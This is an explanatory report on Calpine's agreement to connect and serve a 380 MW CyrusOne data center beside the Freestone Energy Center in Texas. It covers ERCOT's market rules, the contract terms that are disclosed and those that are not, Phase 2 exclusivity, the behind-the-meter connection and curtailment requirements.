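# The Constellation and CyrusOne agreement to power a data center beside the Freestone Energy Center in Texas

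## The deal, the companies and the Texas power market

On 9 February 2026 the American power producer Constellation announced that its Calpine unit had signed a 380-megawatt (MW) agreement with CyrusOne, a data center developer and operator in Dallas. Under the agreement, Calpine will connect and serve a new CyrusOne data center beside the Freestone Energy Center, a gas-fired power plant in Freestone County, Texas, about 80 miles southeast of Dallas. Constellation (2026) also said that Calpine had signed an exclusive agreement for a second phase of another 380 MW. Calpine and CyrusOne had agreed in the second half of 2025 on 400 MW for a data center at another gas plant, the Thad Hill Energy Center in Bosque County. Constellation's shares rose by as much as 4% on the day of the Freestone announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Constellation Energy Rises After CyrusOne Texas Freestone Deal*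 (2026).

### The companies

Constellation owns the largest nuclear fleet in the United States. It became an independent company in February 2022, when the utility group Exelon split off its power plants and retail supply business. At the end of 2025 it owned 31,676 MW of generating capacity, according to Constellation's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, and more than two thirds of that was nuclear. In January 2026 it bought Calpine for about $22 billion in shares and cash, which raised its total capacity to about 55,000 MW, or 55 gigawatts (GW).

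Calpine brought Constellation mainly gas-fired plants. According to Constellation's *Form 8-K* (2026), which includes Calpine's annual report for 2025, Calpine ran 60 of them at the end of that year, the largest such fleet in the country, along with geothermal plants and batteries in California. The purchase changed Constellation's position in Texas more than its national totals suggest. Constellation had owned 4,742 MW on the main Texas grid. Calpine held interests in 14 Texas plants with a combined 9,753 MW, and about 9,000 MW remained without the two interests that the US Department of Justice required the companies to sell. Calpine is now a wholly owned subsidiary of Constellation and holds the contracts with CyrusOne.

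CyrusOne operates more than 60 data centers in the United States, Europe and Japan. The investment firms KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners bought it for $15 billion in early 2022 and took it off the stock market. Global Infrastructure Partners is now part of the asset manager BlackRock. Pau, in *Data Center Operator CyrusOne Lays IPO Groundwork*, reports that CyrusOne is preparing to hire banks for a return to the stock market, which could help it pay down the debt it took on to expand. Some of that debt came through KKR, which led part of a $7.9 billion loan to CyrusOne in 2024 with money from its insurance arm and that arm's clients, according to Carrier Management (2025). Eric Schwartz, who was chief executive when CyrusOne signed the Freestone agreement, stepped down in July 2026. John Hatem, who had been in charge of global sales and US construction, succeeded him, according to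 CyrusOne's *John Hatem named Chief Executive Officer* (2026).

A company like CyrusOne is closer to a specialized landlord than to a computing firm. It finds the site, arranges the power, builds the data center and keeps it cool and running. The tenant usually brings the servers and decides what they compute. Some tenants are ordinary businesses that rent part of a building. Others are "hyperscalers", the few technology companies that run cloud and AI services at very large scale, which may rent a whole building made to their specifications. The Thad Hill data center is for a hyperscaler, according to Calpine's annual report.

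Data center tenants pay above all for continuity. Operators aim for "five nines", meaning that the facility works 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025) describes a ten-hour outage in November 2025 at a CyrusOne building in Aurora, Illinois, that handles trillions of dollars of trades a day. Ten hours is more downtime than five nines allows in a century. A developer with customers like these needs a large and very steady power supply.

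### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

The 380 MW in the agreement is a rate, like the speed of a car. The amount of electricity that a data center uses over time is measured in megawatt-hours (MWh), which correspond to the distance traveled: a draw of 380 MW for one hour uses 380 MWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw at the full rate gives

380 MW × 8,760 hours = 3,328,800 MWh,

or about 3.33 million MWh a year. Data centers run day and night, but they seldom draw their maximum all the time. If this one averaged 80% of it, an assumption chosen only for the example, it would use about 2.66 million MWh.

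The first phase at Freestone would use as much electricity as about 290,000 average US homes at full draw, or about 233,000 at 80%. These figures assume that a home uses roughly 11.4 MWh a year, which follows from Constellation's own comparison. The company used a US Environmental Protection Agency calculator to equate the 183 million MWh that its nuclear plants produced in 2025 with the consumption of 16 million homes. Texas homes use more than the national average, mostly because of air conditioning, so the equivalent number of Texas homes is smaller.

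Power companies often convert MW of capacity into a number of homes, and those figures deserve more caution. Before the merger, Calpine described its 28 GW as enough to power about 27 million homes. Constellation now gives the same figure for the combined fleet of 55 GW. The number depends on how many hours a year the plants run and how much electricity each home uses, and neither company states its assumptions. Calpine's plants and batteries delivered 121 million MWh in 2025, enough for fewer than 11 million homes at 11.4 MWh per home a year.

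### How the ERCOT market works

The Freestone plant is on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves about 90% of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT balances supply and demand from moment to moment and runs the wholesale market where generators sell their power, but it owns no power plants or lines. Separate utilities own the lines, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT), the state regulator, oversees both ERCOT and the utilities.

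In most of the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has final authority over wholesale power prices and transmission between states. If it finds a market rate unreasonable, it can impose one based on costs. ERCOT's grid lies inside Texas and has only limited links to its neighbors, and FERC does not regulate its market, although federal reliability standards still apply. The state legislature, the PUCT and ERCOT therefore make the important decisions about connecting a data center at Freestone.

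ERCOT also differs in how generators earn money. In PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, plant owners receive capacity payments for promising to be available in a future year, in addition to what they earn from selling electricity. ERCOT has no capacity market, so generators there earn most of their income from energy sales, plus some from keeping reserves ready. When supply runs short, prices can rise steeply, and a few such hours can make a large difference to a generator's income for the year. Such hours may be rare in a mild year with plenty of supply.

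The key measure for a gas plant is the spark spread, the price of a MWh minus the cost of the gas needed to produce it. Constellation includes market averages in the Calpine filing. In the ERCOT North zone, electricity for the busier hours sold for an average of $37.33 per MWh in 2025, up from $33.63 the year before. Gas rose faster, from $1.87 to $3.01 per million British thermal units (MMBtu). A typical combined-cycle plant burns about 7 MMBtu per MWh, so the spark spread shrank from $20.55 to $16.23 even though power prices rose. In the western part of PJM it was $28.71, before any capacity payment. These are averages of quoted prices, and Calpine's actual earnings depend on when its plants ran and what it had sold in advance.

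A market that pays mainly for energy gives investors little incentive to build plants that will run only a few hundred hours a year. Texas has responded by offering public loans through the Texas Energy Fund. The first plant to open with one of these loans was Pin Oak, a gas-fired peaking plant next to Freestone that runs when demand is highest. It opened on 5 May 2026 with a capacity of 460 MW, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Celebrates Opening Of 460 MW Power Plant In Central Texas* (2026). Calpine had borrowed about $278 million from the fund to build it.

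### Why an early connection is valuable

An empty data center costs its owner interest and brings in no rent. Delay can be worse for the tenant, because AI chips are expensive and lose value as better ones come out. Developers therefore care a great deal about how soon the power arrives. The industry calls this "speed to power", and EnergyTech's *Constellation, Calpine Developing Co-located Gas-Fired Power for Texas Data Center* describes it as a key objective for developers.

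Calpine announced the first Thad Hill contract with CyrusOne in July 2025 and expected the data center to be operating by the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year and a half later. Calpine's Pin Oak power plant, which it began developing in February 2023, took more than three years to open, even with a state loan and a site beside an existing power station. Two projects are a small sample, but the difference suggests why a developer would rather connect a data center to a plant that already runs than wait for a new one.

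When announcing the Freestone deal, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said that existing infrastructure and grid connections let the company help customers "move quickly". Howland (2026), in *Existing power plants are 'bedrock' in supplying data centers*, reports that the company made the same point in its August results. Even beside a running plant, a customer of this size must still go through the Texas process for connecting large loads. At the time of Howland's article, Constellation still expected Batch Zero, ERCOT's first joint study of many such requests, to resume without "meaningful delay".

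### The Freestone plant

The Freestone Energy Center stands on about 506 acres near the town of Fairfield. It is a combined-cycle plant, in which gas burns in a turbine that spins a generator, and the hot exhaust then produces steam to drive a second turbine with its own generator. The steam is made in a boiler called a heat recovery steam generator. Calpine lists four gas turbines, four of these boilers and two steam turbines, arranged in two blocks that can operate largely independently of each other.

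Both blocks started up in the summer of 2002, so the plant is 24 years old. GridInfo's *Freestone Energy Center*, a compilation of federal data on each generator, lists four gas turbines of 166.7 MW each and two steam turbines of 184.6 MW each. Their total nameplate capacity, the maximum output rated by the manufacturer, is 1,036 MW. The plant feeds into the 345-kilovolt network of Oncor, the local transmission utility. According to the same data, its annual gas use is about 7.9 MMBtu per MWh, so it turns roughly 43% of the energy in the gas into electricity.

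Calpine owns 75% of the Freestone plant. In December 2010 it sold the other 25% to Rayburn Country Electric Cooperative, which buys and produces power for a group of rural electric cooperatives. Each owner has a share of the whole plant rather than particular turbines. Calpine's annual reports count only its own share, so their figures for Freestone are a quarter lower than the plant's totals.

| | Whole plant | Calpine's 75% |
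|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 1,036 MW | 777 MW |
| Capacity in summer | 1,032 MW | 776 MW |
| Capacity at the year's average temperature | about 1,079 MW | 809 MW |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | about 6.48 million MWh | 4.86 million MWh |

The whole-plant figures marked "about" are Calpine's share divided by 0.75. Capacity falls in summer because hot air is thinner, so a gas turbine takes in less of it. That matters in Texas, where demand for air conditioning peaks on the same hot afternoons.

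Phase 1 of the CyrusOne campus equals a little over a third of the plant's capacity but almost half of Calpine's share. The two phases together, at 760 MW, would come within 16 MW of the most Calpine's share can produce in summer.

Freestone was already heavily used before CyrusOne arrived. In 2025 it generated about 71% of what it would have produced by running at nameplate capacity all year, compared with an average of 60.7% for Calpine's Texas plants, excluding peaking plants. GridInfo's annual figure, updated to June 2026, is 6.0 million MWh, somewhat lower than the 2025 output. A Phase 1 data center at full draw would use about half as much electricity as Freestone generated in 2025. Calpine and Rayburn were already selling or supplying all of that year's output to others.

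Pin Oak is a separate power station 0.3 miles from Freestone. Power Magazine's *Constellation, CyrusOne Announce Deal for Texas Data Center* (2026) and other coverage give Freestone's capacity as 1,036 MW, which doesn't include Pin Oak. Freestone can take up to 12 hours to reach full output from a cold start and is best suited to long runs, while Pin Oak is meant to start quickly when the grid is short of power.

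## What the agreement provides and what remains undisclosed

Calpine and CyrusOne have not published their contract. Together, the announcement of 9 February 2026, Constellation's reports to investors and a CyrusOne web page for Freestone County residents give the size of the first phase and the kinds of service Calpine will provide. The price, the length of the contract and the consequences of a failure by either side remain private.

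### Phase 1

Constellation announced that the agreement provides CyrusOne with "access to power, grid connectivity and site infrastructure" for a 380 MW data center. Constellation did not define these three items in the announcement, although some later statements help clarify them.

"Access to power" is less specific than a promise to deliver a certain number of MWh. The 380 MW could be the most the data center may draw at any moment. It could also be an amount CyrusOne has to pay for whether or not it uses it. Suppliers often ask very large customers for minimum payments because they set aside capacity for them that they could otherwise sell. Neither company has said whether Calpine asked for minimum payments here.

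Grid connectivity includes a new substation, whose transformers and switches will supply power to the data center. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told investors on 11 May 2026 that the substation was under construction and that the company expected to energize it in the fourth quarter (Constellation, *CEG Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). In its results that day, Constellation (2026) reported that the PUCT had approved the site's net metering application, subject to conditions. CyrusOne needs both that approval and its contract with Calpine.

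CyrusOne also needs contracts with other companies. On its page for residents, *Freestone County, Texas*, it promises to pay for all the transmission upgrades that the campus requires. It also says it "will enter into agreements with local utility providers" to cover the electricity it uses and its share of grid costs. The future tense means that the deal with Calpine did not settle every charge CyrusOne will pay for power.

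The third item, site infrastructure, is the least clear. It could mean roads, drainage and water lines, or electrical equipment between the substation and the buildings, and it may include land.

Constellation said that the project would use its Powered Land Capabilities. Calpine introduced this name in July 2025 for a package of generation, land and a grid connection for large customers. Constellation's *Earnings Conference Call First Quarter 2026* (2026), a set of slides for investors, describes powered land as "shovel ready" data center sites with power, permits and a direct connection. The land lies beside an existing power plant or already has a link to the grid. A suitable site needs enough land next to the plant, and the local utility must be able to approve and serve the new load quickly enough to compete with other locations. This describes the product in general, and a particular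 customer may not buy every part of it. For example, the Freestone announcement doesn't mention permits.

### Whether CyrusOne is buying the plant's output

EnergyTech called the deal a power purchase agreement and reported that CyrusOne had signed up for 380 MW of co-located gas-fired generating capacity. A power purchase agreement is a multi-year contract to buy electricity at an agreed price or pricing formula, often from one named plant.

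Constellation has a contract of this kind with Microsoft. It covers 20 years of output from the Crane Clean Energy Center, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that Constellation is restarting. In its 2025 results, published two weeks after the Freestone announcement, Constellation (2026) called the Microsoft contract a power purchase agreement, gave its length and named the plant. It described the CyrusOne contract only as an agreement "to connect and serve" a data center, and did not say it had sold CyrusOne any of Freestone's output.

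Dominguez's later remarks make dedicated output look even less likely. In May he said that the company's Powered Land deals beside gas plants "allow full access to the grid", so customers could combine them with electricity from nuclear plants elsewhere. Constellation was already working with customers on such offers, which would be of little use to a customer committed to buying all its electricity from the gas plant next door. In a March business update to investors (Constellation, 2026), Dominguez described Calpine's contracts as ranging from "speed to power and grid connection" for data centers to long-term capacity and reliability agreements for other customers.

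CyrusOne tells residents that the campus will use "both grid and onsite generation". It doesn't say whether "onsite generation" means the Freestone plant, its own backup generators or both.

Calpine is presumably selling CyrusOne some electricity, since the companies use the words "serve" and "provide power". When they expanded the Thad Hill deal in November 2025, they called it a "power supply agreement". EnergyTech's label may therefore be loosely right, but nothing the companies have said suggests that 380 MW of the plant now belongs to CyrusOne.

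EnergyTech's article also mistakenly describes the Freestone Energy Center as a plant under development, with a state loan, that would start generating by the summer of 2026. That description fits the neighboring Pin Oak plant, which Calpine began developing well before it had any agreement with CyrusOne for this site.

### Exclusivity in Phase 2

For the second 380 MW, Constellation wrote that Calpine had "entered into an exclusive agreement to provide" the same three items. On its own, that wording could mean either a finished contract with Calpine as the only supplier or a promise by one or both companies not to deal with anyone else while they work out the terms.

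Constellation's May slides favor the second reading. They put the company's Powered Land total at 780 MW "signed to-date with exclusivity for an incremental 380 MWs". The slide was meant to show investors how well this business was going, so Constellation had good reason to count Phase 2 as signed if it could.

Constellation has not said which company the exclusivity agreement binds, or for how long. Such agreements normally restrict whom the parties may deal with. If this one binds Calpine, Calpine cannot offer the same power and connection to another data center developer while it lasts. That would protect CyrusOne from building half a campus and then losing the remaining capacity to another customer. If the agreement binds CyrusOne, CyrusOne cannot turn to a rival supplier for Phase 2.

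Exclusivity alone does not oblige CyrusOne to build the second phase or Calpine to supply it at any particular price. The agreement may include such obligations, a reservation fee, or a deadline for signing a full contract, but the companies have not mentioned any.

Press reports described Phase 2 in firmer terms than the evidence allows. Finviz's *Constellation Energy Gains On Robust Nuclear, Renewable Performance* called it an "exclusive option", which would let CyrusOne require Calpine to provide the 380 MW on terms already agreed. Constellation never used the word "option", and two companies can agree to negotiate only with each other long before they agree on a price. Bloomberg left out the exclusivity and reported "a deal to provide" the power. EnergyTech made the strongest claim, that Calpine had contracted to deliver it, which is hard to reconcile with Constellation's own count three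 months later.

At Thad Hill, Calpine signed the first 190 MW in July 2025, when it already spoke of delivering up to 400 MW, and announced the second phase, the remaining 210 MW, about three months later. Three months after the Freestone announcement, Constellation still described Phase 2 there as an exclusive agreement. This is only weak evidence of difficulty, because Freestone's second phase is almost twice as large as Thad Hill's and may depend on land, a tenant or further work on the grid.

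### The count of contracted megawatts

Constellation put a larger number under the headline of its February announcement: "over 1100 MW under contract for CyrusOne data centers in Texas". The figure is the sum of both phases at Thad Hill and both at Freestone:

190 MW + 210 MW + 380 MW + 380 MW = 1,160 MW.

Without Phase 2 at Freestone, the total is 780 MW, which is the figure Constellation reported as signed in May and the better one for firm agreements. Most readers would take "1100 MW under contract" to mean that CyrusOne had contracted for that much power, but the companies have announced only exclusivity for about a third of it. The headline is defensible only in the narrow sense that an exclusivity agreement is also a contract.

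The two sites with CyrusOne account for all of the 780 MW, so when Dominguez referred in May to "our 3 data center projects in Texas", he was probably counting the two Thad Hill contracts separately, not including a third site. EnergyTech must have done the same when it called Freestone the third agreement between the companies.

### The Thad Hill agreements

Calpine and CyrusOne had used this model once before, at the Thad Hill Energy Center in Bosque County. On 30 July 2025, Calpine (2025) announced a 190 MW agreement to serve a data center campus beside the plant that CyrusOne calls DFW10. Construction of the campus had already begun. The first phase was to cover more than 190,000 square feet, and Calpine put the investment at $1.2 billion. It described the project as the first of its kind.

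CyrusOne (2025) then announced the 210 MW expansion on 3 November, keeping the original target of opening by the fourth quarter of 2026. Andrew Novotny, Calpine's chief executive at the time, said he was especially proud that the companies would coordinate their operations when power is scarce.

It is unclear whether DFW10 has opened. The target period runs until 31 December 2026, so the project was not yet late in early December. In May, Dominguez told an analyst that the data centers and other large projects under discussion in ERCOT were still being built and not yet drawing power. He was describing the whole market, and some of those projects may have started up since.

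The companies described the two deals in similar but not identical terms:

| | Thad Hill | Freestone |
|---|---|---|
| Signed capacity | 400 MW | 380 MW |
| Capacity under exclusivity | None announced | 380 MW |
| What Calpine provides | "Power, grid connection, and land" | "Power, grid connectivity and site infrastructure" |
| Type of data center | Hyperscale | Not specified |
| Generation behind the supply | Calpine's Texas fleet of about 9,000 MW | Not specified |
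| Stated investment | $1.2 billion | Over $500 million |
| Target date | Data center open by the fourth quarter of 2026 | Substation energized in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

Both Thad Hill announcements list land as part of the deal, but the Freestone announcement does not. This may only be a difference in wording. In November 2025 Eric Schwartz, who then ran CyrusOne, used the phrase "power, grid connectivity and site infrastructure" for Thad Hill, even though that deal included land. Constellation may have reused his phrase for Freestone.

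However, at least some of the campus land probably comes from owners other than Calpine, and Calpine may not be providing any. CyrusOne's page for residents says that the company works with "landowners who choose to sell their properties" and that all its purchases are voluntary, which would be an odd way to describe a site that came entirely from Calpine.

The investment figures are much less useful for comparison. Calpine announced the $1.2 billion when it had signed only 190 MW, which works out to about $6.3 million per MW, or $3 million per MW over the full 400 MW. CyrusOne's figure for Freestone is "over $500 million", with no upper limit, and covers "multiple phases". If that means both phases, $500 million would be less than $0.7 million per MW, and even for Phase 1 alone it would be only $1.3 million. Construction costs are unlikely to differ that much between two campuses by the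 same developer, so the companies probably counted different things.

### Price, length and delivery

Constellation gave no price for the Freestone contract in its announcement, in its February and May results, or on its March and May investor calls. For deals of this type, it estimated in its May slides that a further 1,000 MW of Powered Land at gas plants would earn a "$10-$25/MWh premium for long-term agreement". Phase 1 would use 3.33 million MWh a year at full draw, so a premium in that range would come to between $33 million and $83 million a year before tax. Constellation called its estimates illustrative. The premium is also added to some other price, so the range doesn't show what CyrusOne pays in total.

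Constellation's forecasts don't narrow this down. According to the transcript in Intrinsic Alpha's *Constellation Energy Corporation*, the chief financial officer, Shane Smith, said in March that the earnings outlook to 2029 included only the long-term nuclear and gas agreements the company had already announced. Phase 1 at Freestone is presumably among them, but Smith did not separate its contribution from that of much larger contracts.

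How the price is set could matter as much as its level. A fixed price would leave Calpine with the risk of rising gas prices, while a price that follows the gas market would pass that risk to CyrusOne or its tenant. The average gas price that Constellation quotes for Texas rose by $1.14 per MMBtu between 2024 and 2025. Freestone burns about 7.9 MMBtu for each MWh, so such an increase adds about $9 to the fuel cost of a MWh, or $30 million a year for a data center at full draw using power made at Freestone's efficiency.

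The length of the contract is also uncertain. In February, Dominguez listed CyrusOne with Microsoft and Meta among Constellation's "long-term agreements", but the company did not say how many years the CyrusOne agreement would last. A 20-year term like Microsoft's, starting in 2027, would end when the Freestone plant was about 45 years old. Calpine would take a considerable risk by promising power from that plant alone for so long, and a promise to supply power from any available source would be easier to keep.

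Calpine publicly described a broader commitment at Thad Hill, writing that its Texas fleet and its wholesale and retail business would be capable of delivering up to 400 MW to data centers in Bosque County. The Freestone announcement has no equivalent statement. Constellation wrote only that electricity would continue "to flow to the regional grid", which is consistent with either a broader or a narrower commitment.

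There are practical reasons to expect the same approach at Freestone. Gas plants stop for maintenance and sometimes break down, while a data center needs almost uninterrupted power. Calpine's share of the plant's output would also barely cover both phases on a hot afternoon. Supply from the wider fleet, delivered over the grid, would solve these problems. This is an inference from the plant's limits and the earlier deal, and the contract could still give CyrusOne first claim on Freestone's output.

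Neither company has given a date for the start of service. CyrusOne broke ground on 4 June 2026, according to the Freestone County Times notice *Breaking Ground at New AI Data Center* (2026). An energized substation makes delivery possible, but the data center also needs finished buildings and installed servers. At Thad Hill, CyrusOne allowed itself more than a year to begin service after construction was already under way. A similar pace at Freestone would put the opening in the second half of 2027 or later. The campus will probably not reach 380 MW at once, since CyrusOne expects to bring buildings online over several years. The companies have not published a schedule for that growth or said whether Calpine's payments begin with the substation, with the first building or at some other point.

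There is no public information on what Calpine would owe if the connection is late or the power fails, what CyrusOne would owe if it needs less power than it reserved, or whether either company can leave the agreement if a permit or grid approval doesn't come through. A contract like this would normally cover these points. Constellation also hasn't disclosed how CyrusOne will meet its obligations at Freestone when the grid is short of power. In May, Dominguez said that customers at the Texas projects were using backup generation in some cases and accepting full curtailment in another, but he didn't name the sites.

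### The tenant and the AI label

CyrusOne will not name the company that will use the data center. On its page for residents, it cites confidentiality agreements with its customers. This suggests that it has a tenant, but it could give the same answer while still negotiating with several candidates.

The local newspaper's headline called the project an "AI Data Center", but the notice below it, written in CyrusOne's voice, doesn't mention AI or name a tenant. The notice thanks local officials, Calpine and the construction company Rogers-O'Brien.

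Constellation has come closer to linking the project to AI. Dominguez said in the February announcement that the company was helping to keep America "at the forefront of AI and digital technology". In the same document, CyrusOne describes its data centers as suited to "AI-driven applications", among other uses. Both statements are about the companies' business in general and were made when a link to AI was attractive to investors. For residents, CyrusOne gave other examples of what data centers do, such as handling email, direct deposits, online classes and calls to emergency services.

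The size of the project is better evidence that it will serve AI. Few customers other than the hyperscalers could use 380 MW at one site, and those companies are spending heavily on AI. According to Constellation's May slides, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon plan $710 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. CyrusOne's similar campus at Thad Hill is for a hyperscaler, and John Hatem, then CyrusOne's chief operating officer, cited demand from AI when the companies announced it. AI will therefore likely account for much of the computing at Freestone. But a hyperscaler could also use the buildings for ordinary cloud services, or change the mix from year to year, and nobody outside the deal knows what the first tenant intends.

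## How the data center would draw power beside the plant

The Freestone data center will connect behind the meter, which means it will share the power plant's grid connection and take electricity before it reaches the meter between the plant and the grid. The PUCT approved this arrangement in May 2026 for a 760 MW data center and a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). The data center will draw from the grid whenever it needs more power than the plant is producing. When the grid runs short of power, ERCOT can order the data center to stop drawing power so that the plant's whole output goes to other customers.

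### From the turbines to the servers

Generators the size of Freestone's six usually produce electricity at roughly 15 to 20 kilovolts (kV). Transformers raise that to 345 kV, because carrying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, which reduces the energy lost as heat in the wires. The power then enters the switchyard, a fenced area of conductors and circuit breakers where the output of all six generators comes together. The breakers let operators disconnect one generator or line while the others keep running.

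The plant's switchyard connects to Oncor's network, probably at a substation called Richland Chambers. InfraSure's *Freestone Battery Storage Project (ERCOT-28INR0055)*, a summary of data on projects waiting to connect, names that substation as the connection point for a battery that Calpine's local subsidiary has proposed. It also lists Richland Chambers as the nearest substation to the existing plant, less than 10 kilometers away, but that listing is based on map data and doesn't prove that the plant's own lines end there.

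The data center will connect on the plant's side of the grid meter. Its new substation will lower the voltage for distribution around the campus, commonly to 34.5 kV or less. Smaller transformers at each building will lower it again to the few hundred volts that the equipment uses.

Neither company has published a wiring diagram, so it is unclear how much equipment the plant and the data center will share. According to Moorty's *Co-Located Load Generation in ERCOT*, one attraction of building beside a plant is that a data center can use some of the transformers and switchgear already there. At Freestone, Phase 2 will need at least some new cable. CyrusOne is buying 218.1 acres for that phase on the far side of FM 488, a public road, according to the Freestone County Times' *Concerns Raised & Addressed Regarding Data Center Construction in Freestone County* (2026).

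Data centers normally have batteries that power the servers from the moment the supply fails until backup generators start. CyrusOne says that its generators will run infrequently, mainly for maintenance tests and power interruptions. It hasn't said how many it will install at Freestone, what fuel they will burn or whether they could power the entire campus. If each produced 3 MW, a common size at large data centers, supplying 380 MW would take about 127 running at once, plus spares.

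### Front of the meter

A data center next to a power plant can have its own connection to the utility's network instead of sharing the plant's. In this front-of-the-meter arrangement, one meter records all the electricity the data center uses and another records all the electricity the plant sends out. The data center buys its electricity through a supplier, which could be the plant's owner, but the plant still sells its output into the market as before.

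The data center would also pay transmission charges on its own use. Texas divides the cost of its high-voltage lines according to how much power customers draw during four intervals a year, the 15 minutes of highest ERCOT demand in each month from June through September. A large customer can reduce its bill by cutting its use in those intervals, but it has to guess when they will come.

If the plant suddenly shuts down, or "trips", other power stations and reserves make up the loss, and the data center keeps drawing the same power, like any other customer. Planned maintenance at the plant also affects the data center only through any change in market prices. Being next to the plant would mainly help the data center by giving it land and strong transmission lines nearby.

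### Behind the meter

When the data center connects behind the meter, the meter at the grid connection records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. If Freestone produces 1,032 MW and the data center draws 380 MW, the meter shows 652 MW flowing to the grid. Calpine would need another meter inside the site to bill CyrusOne. ERCOT calls this kind of site a private use network.

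In Armstrong County, Texas, two data centers already share one grid connection and settlement meter with a 265.5 MW wind farm, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*.

Netting can greatly reduce transmission charges. Moorty explains that ERCOT allocates these costs to a private use network according to its net consumption, if any, during the four peak intervals. He puts the saving at more than $50,000 per MW a year. At that rate, Phase 1 at full draw would save at least $19 million a year, and the two phases together at least $38 million. The saving depends on the plant running during those intervals, which is likely because power is usually valuable then. If the plant broke down during one, the site could become a net consumer and owe charges for that interval.

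These savings may change. PUCT staff have considered basing transmission charges on more peaks and measuring each over a longer interval, as Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* explains. A site that nearly always exports would still save money under that method. CyrusOne has promised to pay its "fair share of grid costs," but that share could be very small under a method that counts only net use.

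When a plant trips behind the meter, the flow at the grid connection can reverse. If Freestone tripped with Phase 1 running, the site would go from exporting 652 MW to importing 380 MW. The grid would lose 1,032 MW, the same as if the plant tripped with no data center beside it. ERCOT therefore needs no more reserves than before to cover the sudden loss of the plant. The servers should keep running because the data center stays connected to the grid.

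Sharing a connection creates an extra risk, because a fault in the common switchyard or on the lines beyond it could cut the data center off from the plant and the grid at the same time. The data center would then depend on its batteries and backup generators. In principle, a plant can keep supplying a neighbor while both are isolated from the grid, but neither Calpine nor CyrusOne has described such a plan for Freestone.

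Maintenance is easier to manage because Calpine can schedule it for spring or fall, when demand is usually lower, and take one of the plant's two blocks out of service while the other keeps running. The data center can draw power from the grid to cover any shortfall.

### The evidence for Freestone

Before the PUCT's decision, the companies' public statements were consistent with either arrangement, including CyrusOne's mention of "both grid and onsite generation". Latitude Media's *How a Crusoe Google campus became Texas co-location test case* was more specific, reporting that CyrusOne and Calpine were seeking approval for a 760 MW campus behind the meter. ERCOT's account of the May decision settles the question, because it describes an approved net metering arrangement and gives the sizes of the plant and the data center.

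The plant in the approval is almost certainly the older Freestone plant, without Pin Oak. GridInfo lists winter capacities of 179 MW for each gas turbine and 189.6 MW for each steam turbine, for a total of about 1,095 MW. That is close to the 1,099 MW in ERCOT's account, and adding Pin Oak would bring the total above 1,500 MW. The approval allows the companies to connect 760 MW, which covers both phases of the data center, but does not require them to build that much.

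CyrusOne's "onsite generation" therefore most likely means the Freestone plant, perhaps with the campus's own backup generators. Pin Oak is a poor candidate because it has a state loan that runs until October 2045. The loan program funds projects that add new power to the ERCOT region, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan*. In comments to the PUCT on the program's rules, Calpine discussed a provision that denies loans to plants whose operation "primarily serves an industrial load" or a private use network.

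The proposed 210.5 MW battery is a more remote possibility. It could start operating in December 2028, but it had no signed connection agreement when InfraSure compiled its summary. Calpine hasn't publicly linked it to the data center.

Even when all its equipment is working, the Freestone plant may not meet the data center's full demand at every hour. A Department of Energy list of Texas plants (2022) gives each Freestone block a maximum sustained winter output of about 501 MW and a minimum of 125 to 130 MW. With both blocks at their minimum, the plant would produce about 256 MW, and Phase 1 at full draw would take the remaining 124 MW from the grid. Calpine might prefer to run this way on a windy night, when buying power from the market can cost less than burning its own gas. The companies haven't said whether their contract allows it.

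### Transmission capacity at the site

CyrusOne tells residents that it chose the site because the grid there "already has available transmission capacity." This is plausible because Oncor's lines carry more than 1,000 MW away from the plant and can also carry power toward it. On an ordinary day, when the plant is running, a data center behind the meter reduces the flow on those lines.

Supplying the data center is harder when the plant is down, because the network then has to bring in up to 760 MW for the data center while other plants replace the power Freestone normally sends out. CyrusOne says load studies confirm that the network can take the data center at this location. ERCOT also has to review such an arrangement before the PUCT decides on it. Vegas, Rickerson and Seely wrote in *Update on ERCOT Interim Process for Net Metering Arrangement Study Details* (2025) that ERCOT planned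 to use its existing study process for large loads to check whether the transmission system would remain secure.

CyrusOne has promised to pay for all the transmission upgrades the campus requires. This is compatible with its claim of spare capacity, because a campus near a strong line can still need additions such as new breakers or a short connection. But CyrusOne hasn't published a list of upgrades or their cost, so residents can't tell how much work the promise covers.

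### How curtailment works

Curtailment at Freestone involves both the data center and the plant. Suppose ERCOT expects a shortage on a hot August evening, when solar output is falling and air conditioners are still running. Its control room first tells both to get ready, but nobody has to cut anything yet. If conditions get worse, ERCOT sends an instruction. Within 30 minutes, the data center must reduce its use or switch to backup generation, and the plant must send its available output to the grid. ERCOT later tells them when they can return to normal.

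If the plant is already running at full output, its turbines carry on as before, and the power the data center gives up flows out through the meter. If the plant is running below its maximum, the operators have to raise its output. A completely cold block would start far too slowly to meet the deadline.

The data center has two main options. It can start its generators and move the servers onto them, using the batteries to cover any gap. This keeps the computing running, though neighbors may hear the generators. Or it can shut servers down, which may be acceptable for work that can wait but not for a service such as payments.

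Shutting down AI computing can be difficult because a single job may run across thousands of chips. Crusoe, the developer of the Armstrong County campus, told the PUCT that it would need at least an hour to shut down, according to Latitude Media. It argued that a faster shutdown could cause "cascading hardware failures" and destroy work that it could not recover. The PUCT kept the 30-minute limit, which also applies at Freestone, reasoning that ERCOT's operational needs outweighed concerns about particular facilities.

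The objection is weaker for a campus with enough backup generation to keep all its servers running. Without that much backup, CyrusOne's tenant would need to save its work and stop safely within half an hour. Dominguez said in May that Calpine's Texas customers had chosen different methods, so Calpine's other deals don't show which method CyrusOne will use.

Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that a July PUCT order requires the second Armstrong County data center to be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a physical breaker if ordinary means fail. Opening the breaker would disconnect the supply even if the computing equipment wasn't ready.

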